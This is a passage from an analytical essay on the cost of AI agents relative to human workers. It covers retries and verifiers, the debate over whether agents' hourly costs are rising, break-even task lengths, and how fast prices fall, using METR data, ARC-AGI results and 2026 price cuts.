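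The horizons depend heavily on the assumed human price. At $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400. That is above the run's spending limit, so the figure is based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing further. The ranking of the two best models is more robust than the dollar figures, although the two models swap places at the lowest price.

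### Why agents lead early and fall behind later

If an agent beats a person at $1,000, a company can't assume that running it ten times would bring ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and a robot picks the low ones faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones.

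Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. People find unpicked apples at rate h per dollar and the robot finds those within its reach at rate a per dollar. After spending x on people and y on the robot, the share of apples left is

λe^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ)e^(−hx).

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person would, with a = 1 and h = 0.1 per $1,000. For $1,000, the robot alone picks 25% of all the apples, while people alone would pick 10%. For $10,000, the robot picks the 40% it can reach, while people would pick 63%. The robot and people pick the same share at about $5,100, which is the robot's expenditure horizon.

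The robot picks fewer apples on its second run than on its first because many of the low ones are already gone. In the example, it picks 9% of the apples for the second $1,000 instead of 25%, and only 3% for the third. People also pick fewer apples per $1,000 as the tree empties, but they still pick the same fraction of the remaining apples each time, high or low.

A buyer who understands this will start with the robot and switch to people once a dollar buys more from them. Cunningham and Shetty show that the switch comes when spending on the robot reaches

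(1 ÷ a) × ln[λ(a − h) ÷ ((1 − λ)h)].

With the numbers above, this is ln 6, or about $1,800, well short of the horizon. When a better model comes out, agents can do tasks that were previously out of reach. This account therefore predicts that progress will jump with each new generation of agents, after which people will again do most of the work.

The model also implies that an agent will look worse when its horizon is measured on a problem that other agents have already worked on. METR's starting point included at least one improvement by an AI. Cunningham and Shetty judged that the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional would in a week, or, in another passage, in about a month. They cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. The agent kept about 20 changes, for a gain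 of about 11%, and all of these were real improvements that Karpathy had missed, though none was a deep idea.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out people who work with an AI assistant and the possibility that a human discovery opens up new easy improvements for agents. It also assumes that people can find some kinds of improvement that agents can't. Once agents can find them all, nothing in the model makes them fall behind at large budgets.

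### Retries need a way to recognise success

On tasks with a right answer, the obvious way to spend more is to make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage approaches certainty as N grows for any p above zero, but two problems limit this way of buying success.

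One is that difficulty varies, as it did with the firm's 100 faults. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from a competition mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Its measured success rates imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

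The other is that somebody has to pick out the right answer. With enough tries, the same model produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but if the user takes the most common answer, the success rate stays near 43%. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that voting among three or four answers did not lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any of their six test sets, because the extra answers cost more than they were worth.

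A checking procedure, or verifier, can do better than a vote, but mistakes in the verifier set a ceiling. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and s the chance that an attempt passes at all. If the user picks at random among the attempts that pass, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts is

(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The chance of success never exceeds a ÷ s, however large N becomes. Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.09 and s is 0.18, so even a million attempts give only a 50% chance of success. If the verifier passed just 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling would be 91%. Once the chance of success is near its ceiling, spending money on a better verifier raises it more than spending money on more attempts.

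Such imperfect verifiers are common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that programmers' automatic tests pass some faulty programs. Using several AI judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges.

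The British study shows how much it can help to know when an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each one was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without the answer key, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, while the user would still have to find the right one.

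Checking also costs money. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of retrying a step until a perfect verifier accepts it. In dollars, this is the price of one attempt plus one check, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For the firm's easier faults, where a $20 attempt works half the time, a free automatic test keeps the expected price at $40. If a programmer has to spend $100 worth of time checking each attempt, the price rises to ($20 + $100) ÷ 0.5 = $240, which is more than the $200 it would cost to have the programmer fix the fault.

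### The unit-distance problem

Mathematics suits repeated attempts because experts can recognise a correct proof even if they could not have found it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

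The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI gave it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. After outside mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute, and found that the chance of success rose with compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the internal model found a solution about half the time at the largest compute budget.

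The trouble with averages does not arise for a single problem. If half of all runs succeed and the runs are independent, the cost-of-pass is twice the price of a run, and the chance that ten runs all fail is less than one in a thousand. A forecaster who saw only one failed run, or only runs on a small budget, could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

But this is the price of solving a problem that the model was already known to be able to solve. The price of the discovery also includes the failed runs on other problems in the collection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls such announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies often don't disclose how many problems they tried or how much computing they used. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) states that the model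 produced the mathematics of its proof in one shot, but that also leaves the number of other attempts unknown.

A little information can replace a lot of searching. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. The hint was easy to produce only because someone already knew the answer.

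Checking the proof also took work. Specialists had to read an 18-page argument that applied advanced number theory to a question about geometry. Other people later translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI reports that this took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep earlier result that nobody had put into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later version that needs only 14,831 lines but assumes two earlier results without proving them.

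## Whether AI agents are becoming dearer relative to people

Since 2019, METR's time horizons for the best AI agents have grown from a few seconds to many hours. Forecasters often extend this trend to estimate when agents will handle tasks that take a person a week or a year. But the cost of running the agents has grown too. If the cost per task grows faster than the time the task takes a person, agents will become less competitive with people on price even as they become able to do longer tasks.

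*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, argued that AI agents may be becoming more expensive relative to people. By Ord's figures, over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and came to use about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Better methods offset part of that growth, but few people had asked how much. If the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take people, triples every year and the cost per task also triples, agents will keep costing the same fraction of a human wage. If the cost per task grows fivefold instead, that fraction will rise by two-thirds every year.

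### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are those a person would need for the task, as in METR's horizons, so an agent with a two-hour horizon that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

This cost can't be calculated from METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs a model until its results stop improving and sometimes continues well past that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the horizon each agent reaches against the cost of its tokens. Both axes are logarithmic, so each constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, along which task length doubles when spending doubles. The human curve is close to such a line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight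 times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten. For each agent, Ord drew the cheapest constant-cost line that touches its curve. The line touches the curve at the agent's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. Ord also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves look flat.

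| Worker | Hourly cost at a cheaper point | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. It would also fail at half of the two-hour tasks.

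Ord found that the models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference drives part of METR's trend. If so, agents will be able to do more and more tasks that aren't worth paying them to do, and practical use will lag further behind the published horizons.

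Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower. Some agents submitted their answers only at the last moment, which created a false jump at the end of their curves. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not fit trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, covers more models and shows a similar pattern, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. In a later forum comment, Ord said the evidence was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

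### A reply from METR's task records

In 2026 a critic on LessWrong tried to determine whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to people, using METR's records of individual tasks. The critic divided the inference cost of successful attempts by the cost of having a person do the same tasks. The comparison used tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's 50% horizon. For the leading models the median ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, and it had not risen from one generation to the next.

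The critic also asked how fast horizons would have grown if employers had refused to spend much. An "affordable" horizon is the length of the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. After 2024, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough cheap ones remained for the horizon to grow about as fast.

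The critic attributes the disagreement with Ord to dividing a spending cap by a time horizon when the two describe tasks of different lengths. In METR's chart, a cost of $10 means that an agent may spend at most $10 on each task, and an unfinished task counts as a failure. The horizon at that cap comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Raising the cap to $20 may make no difference to two-hour tasks, which the agent already finishes for a dollar or two, but it may let the agent finish some eight-hour tasks, which would lengthen the fitted horizon. Dividing the cap by the horizon then treats the budget for an eight-hour task as the cost of a two-hour one.

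For example, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needs a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The critic found that this kind of division overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could easily produce a false trend.

The objection is sound, but the 3% figure leaves out failed attempts, and agents probably succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for them. Counting failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the ratio only doubles, to 6%.

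The prices are also estimates. METR's records give only the total tokens for each attempt, so the critic assumed an even split between input and output and used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter charged twice what Anthropic did. An error that large would not change the conclusion that agents cost far less than people on these tasks. It could hide a rising trend only if it changed steadily from one generation of models to the next.

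The human cost in the ratio is less certain for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR more often has to guess how long people would take on them. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the guessed human time is twice the true one, the agent's cost relative to a person's looks half what it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

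Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons came in this easier range, so a flat ratio of AI to human cost there is weak evidence about tasks that take a person a week.

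### Larger tasks or more spending per hour of work

Ryan Greenblatt had already distinguished two possible reasons for rising inference bills in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be costing more for work that would take a person the same amount of time.

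Suppose an agent costs $3 to run on a task that takes a person one hour and for which the person would charge $120. Its successor costs $24 on an eight-hour task, for which a person would charge $960. The agent's cost has grown eightfold, but it is still 2.5% of the person's, and the next model could repeat this step without raising the ratio. If the successor instead costs $24 on a one-hour task that the old agent could not do, the ratio rises to 20%. Another eightfold increase for a one-hour task would bring it to 160%, making the agent more expensive than the person.

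Greenblatt expects each agent's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra spending helps less and less. Better models move that point towards longer tasks. Where answers are easy to check, an agent might keep improving past that point, but perhaps need eight times the spending to double the length of task it can handle. Each doubling would quadruple the agent's cost relative to a person's.

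Greenblatt illustrated the argument with invented data and only suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from larger tasks. One likely exception was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. METR's task records now support the suspicion for software work but don't settle it for mathematics or research.

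The reply refutes both Ord's claim that the best agents already cost about as much as engineers and the evidence for an exponential rise in hourly costs. That evidence relied heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with the most doubtful prices, and on a division that inflates the figures for all the models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art at release. The same work gets cheaper later, and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that its price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

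Ord's warning still holds in a narrower form. The last gains from any one agent cost far more than the first and may not be worth buying. The critic goes too far in concluding that cost adds no bottleneck beyond capability. METR's tasks come with a way to score the result, but employers often have to pay someone to judge an agent's work. METR's small expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that agents also do worse for the money on some open-ended work, although The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include several newer models.

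### What retries cost on long tasks

A cost ratio of 3% seems to leave room for many retries, though how much room depends on how quickly agents become unreliable as tasks get longer. Ord suggested in an earlier analysis that METR's data roughly fit a constant rate of failure. At such a rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

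Let h be an agent's 50% horizon and T the length of the task, both in human hours. The chance of success is 2^(−T/h). Suppose the agent costs c dollars for each hour of human work, and its employer reruns the whole task until an attempt succeeds. That takes 2^(T/h) attempts on average, each costing cT, so the expected cost is

cT × 2^(T/h).

A person paid w dollars an hour costs wT. The two costs are equal when 2^(T/h) = w ÷ c, which gives a break-even length of

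T = h × log₂(w ÷ c).

If an agent with a 5-hour horizon takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, to do an hour of human work, that work costs $17.60, compared with $150 for a person.

| Task length | Chance of success | Expected agent cost | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $20 | $150 |
| 5 hours | 50% | $176 | $750 |
| 10 hours | 25% | $704 | $1,500 |
| 20 hours | 6% | $5,632 | $3,000 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $180,224 | $6,000 |

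The agent breaks even at about 15.5 hours. A tenfold price cut adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, times the horizon h, which moves the break-even point to 32 hours. Doubling the horizon moves it almost as far. For a month's work of 160 hours, the agent would have to cost less than one four-billionth of the person's wage, so on these assumptions cheaper computing cannot make up for a lack of reliability.

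The assumptions are too harsh in at least two ways. The first is the constant failure rate, which can be checked against METR's figures. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (tdo, 2025), METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. For o3, which had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but METR reported 20. Success drops faster than the formula predicts on short tasks and, if the pattern continues, more slowly on long ones. This test is only suggestive because METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve.

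Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a failure rate that can change during a task. In his model, the chance of success is 2^(−(T/h)^κ), where T is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. From limited data, Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a κ of about 0.67. Ord has since accepted that Hamilton is probably right.

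With κ at 0.7, the expected cost of the 40-hour task falls from about $180,000 to $13,700, and the break-even length rises from 15.5 hours to 25. A tenfold price cut now adds 46 hours to the break-even length instead of 17. A month's work is still too expensive for this agent, which would have to be about 2,500 times cheaper than a person to break even, down from four billion times.

Rerunning the whole task after every failure is also wasteful. The employer could divide the 40-hour task into eight five-hour pieces and have a person spend an hour checking each attempt at a piece. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the agent makes 16 attempts for $1,408 and the checks cost $2,400. The total of $3,808 is well below the $6,000 a person would charge for the whole job.

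Dividing the task helps only because somebody catches the failures early. Without checks, all eight pieces would have to succeed on the first try, which has a chance of 1 in 256. The undivided task has the same chance if the failure rate is constant. With κ at 0.7, dividing the task without checks lowers the chance of success from 5% to 0.4%, because each piece starts again in the riskier early stage.

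Checking now makes up 63% of the cost, so making the agent ten times cheaper would save only a third of the total. Ord made a similar point in a forum comment on this kind of calculation, saying that when the failure rate is falling, the cost of human verification may be what makes long tasks uneconomic. Automated checks avoid much of this cost for work such as code with a good set of tests, but not for work that doesn't divide into separate pieces or whose errors appear only at the end.

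The formula also treats attempts as independent. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks that were roughly as long as its time horizon, and reruns would not have helped with those.

### Why a large bill does not show expensive work

Reports from companies seem to support Ord's fears. In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at Nvidia, told the news site Axios that computing cost his team far more than its employees. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that some heavy users ran up token bills of more than $150,000 a month, and that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year.

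Catanzaro was speaking of computing in general, and a deep-learning team also needs chips to train models and run experiments. But even a bill for agents alone depends on the amount of work as well as its price. Suppose an engineer costs a firm $300,000 for 2,000 hours a year, or $150 an hour. If agents do comparable work for $15 an hour, and the engineer gives them 20,000 hours of it, their bill also comes to $300,000. The firm spends as much on computing as on the engineer, but each task costs a tenth as much when an agent does it.

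Agents make such volumes easy to reach because one person can run several at once, including overnight. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reports in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August, and that inference for a single researcher could cost up to $2.5 million a year. Those figures measure how much the agents ran, but calculating the price of a task would also require knowing how much usable work they finished.

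Agents that cost a tenth as much as people will be given tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, and some of that work may not be worth even the lower price. Falling token prices also don't guarantee cheaper work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling over the period with usable data, because reasoning models increased their use of tokens faster than token prices fell. If wages hold steady and the price per task stays flat, the cost of agents relative to people also stays flat, rather than rising as Ord feared or falling as steeply as token prices.

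An AI bill is more informative when it covers a finished job. Suppose a firm has agents rewrite a large program in three and a half months under one engineer, for an AI bill of $120,000. Without agents, the job would have taken five people a year and cost $1.5 million, at $300,000 each. The AI bill is 8% of that, and adding the engineer's pay for the period brings the total to around $210,000, or 14%. The firm would still have to guess the $1.5 million figure, since it would not do the job twice. A rewrite may also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

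In other work, such as research, an agent has less to guide it, so it might settle for its first attempt and miss the key finding. A cheap but flawed attempt can still save money if someone can fix it quickly. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours at $150 an hour, and an agent can draft it for $50. If the employee can check and correct the draft in three hours, the report costs $500 instead of $1,500. If the employee has to redo the analysis to find the errors, the report costs $1,550, and the agent's price makes little difference.

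## How fast a given capability becomes cheap

On METR's software tasks, the leading agents already cost a few percent of what a person would charge, so employers had no reason to wait for lower prices. Other capabilities first appear at prices almost nobody would pay. For those, a forecaster needs to estimate the cost lag, the time from a capability's first demonstration until it is available at a stated price.

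### Deriving the lag

Suppose the first system to do a task costs R times the target price, and the price of doing that task falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the price is R ÷ g^t times the target. It reaches the target when g^t = R, so the lag in years is

t = ln R ÷ ln g.

| Yearly fall in price | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
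| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |

Errors in R, the ratio of the first system's cost to the target, affect the lag less than errors in g, the factor by which prices fall each year. If prices fall fivefold a year, raising R from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only five months to the lag. If R stays at 1,000 but prices fall threefold a year instead of fivefold, the lag grows by two years.

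R also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The target is the price of the cheapest alternative if the question is when a system will be cost-competitive, and the most that any buyer would pay if the question is when it will be affordable. If that buyer is rich, there may be no lag.

### Two measurements of the yearly fall

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked how the price per token of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million. Across all the milestones, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in one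 to three years. The fastest falls all came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens reasoning models use for intermediate steps. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025. The paper excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

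| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Lag for R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.1 years |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 2.8 years |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 4.5 years |

The researchers summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, but the underlying estimates are much less certain than that range suggests. On the science questions, the confidence interval for the lag runs from 2.8 to 7.7 years. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in costs.

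Their figures are probably a better guide than the 40-fold one, because they include the extra tokens and cover many more models. They also leave out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But the rates behind these averages vary widely. The cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

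### Cheaper capabilities and dearer leaders

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold because the falling price is for a fixed score, while the rising price is for the best score available, which is higher each year. In the invented example below, any given score becomes ten times cheaper every year, and each year's best score costs five times as much as the previous year's best did when it was new.

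| Year of purchase | Best score of 2024 | Best score of 2025 | Best score of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 | Not available | Not available |
| 2025 | $1 | $50 | Not available |
| 2026 | $0.10 | $5 | $250 |

A buyer who will pay at most $1 can get the best score of 2024 after one year, that of 2025 after 1.7 years and that of 2026 after 2.4 years. If the cost of the best score grows by a factor of f each year, and the cost of a given score falls by a factor of g, the lag grows by ln f ÷ ln g years each year. Here the lag grows by 0.7 years each year, so ten years of progress at the frontier would take 17 years to reach this buyer. The lag may not grow if newer systems do larger tasks that a person would also charge more for, because the target price then rises too.

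Higher spending accounts for more of the progress on some benchmarks than on others. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the progress with higher inference prices, and the best scores available below a fixed cost stopped improving. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. At the average rate for that benchmark, a tenfold fall in price would take 11 months, so the lag for one pair of models can be far from the average.

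### Where the savings come from

Ord, whose estimates of agents' hourly costs appeared in the last section, has also argued that inference will remain expensive. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. In Ord's view, this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so each gain raises the cost of every later use. A developer can't spread that cost over many users the way it can spread the cost of training.

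Jean-Stanislas Denain answered this argument for Epoch AI in February 2026. Denain agrees that new abilities often need long outputs and can be expensive at first, but expects the high cost to be short-lived because the price of a fixed capability falls so fast. If the first AI to rebuild a complex piece of software costs $50,000 per job, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $500 in two years. A fivefold yearly fall would take nearly three years to reach the same price.

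Several changes lower the cost of a task. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one. A common method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large model's written reasoning. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Serving software lowers the cost further, for example by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. New chips make each calculation cheaper.

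Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold per year. A forecaster who looked only at the price per token would have wrongly concluded that the cost had risen.

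Competition can lower prices even when the technology doesn't change. To separate the effect of competition from that of technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing. On the science questions, the cost for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. When the researchers included closed models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, so shrinking profit margins may have added a factor of about 1.15. In mathematics, the same comparison gives about 2.5 for margins and 3.3 for algorithms.

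### From $4,560 to 67 cents a puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were very hard for earlier language models. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had paid people about $5 a puzzle for the same work. The foundation now puts o3's cost at $4,560 a puzzle, about 900 times as much, because the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

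Later results show how quickly the price fell. In 2025, The Decoder reported the figures for GPT-5, and that December the programmer Simon Willison quoted ARC Prize's result for GPT-5.2 Pro. The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
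| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, lowest setting | 88.0% | $0.67 |

The price of matching o3's best score fell roughly 6,800-fold in about 18 months, to well below the human price. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the formula would have given an estimate of three to four years just to reach the human price.

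The price has probably fallen further since. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and 89.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model. Luna's output then cost $1.20 per million tokens, so Luna would need to write more than 550,000 tokens per puzzle to cost as much as Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting. The o3 preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle across six attempts.

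This is an unusually fast case, partly because the starting price was so high. OpenAI had pushed o3 far into the flat part of its score curve, where 172 times as much computing raised the score by 12 points. A slightly better model can reach the same score on the steep part of its own curve for a tiny fraction of the money. This may also be why Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest in the highest band of scores. A forecaster who starts from $26, the cost of the six-attempt run, starts at only about five times the human price.

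The $4,560 figure is also an estimate. OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens that version used by the price of a later product, o3-pro. ARC Prize has revised the figure twice, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $3,000.

The puzzles may have been solvable for less than it cost to run o3 on them. By the time of o3's result, a large combination of low-cost contest entries could already score 81% on another hidden set. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

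While ARC-AGI-1 became cheap, newer tests in the series were still expensive. Opus 4.8 needed about $10,000 to score 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into interactive environments without telling them the rules. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the lag between a high score and a cheap one was again short. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 91.25% on a different hidden set for an open-source contest entry that runs offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a computing budget for such entries of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

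### Cheap models may do better on tests than at work

Denain suggests that developers may train small models for the benchmarks researchers use to track prices, which would make the measured prices fall faster than the price of useful work. Denain adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than the large models they are distilled from.

ARC Prize's results partly support the worry. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting. On ARC-AGI-2, it scores 42% and Opus 4.8 scores 62%. Anyone who used the older test to price Opus 4.8's capability would have thought the small model had it. But DeepSeek V4 Flash comes within about a point of Opus 4.8 on both tests, so not every cheap model has this weakness.

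Distillation is also limited because someone must first build the expensive model that the small ones imitate. If the leading companies slowed down, followers could keep making existing capabilities cheaper for a while, but they would have fewer new ones to copy. Denain also suspects that a model below some number of parameters can't be a good general agent, however well its developers distil it. If so, prices would fall more slowly as small models approached that size.

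### The price war of 2026

Prices fell quickly in the second half of 2026, and not only because models became cheaper to run. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts, including an 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, five weeks after OpenAI announced the model. The same model became five times cheaper in a day, a drop that usually takes about a year of progress. Without the cut, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart.

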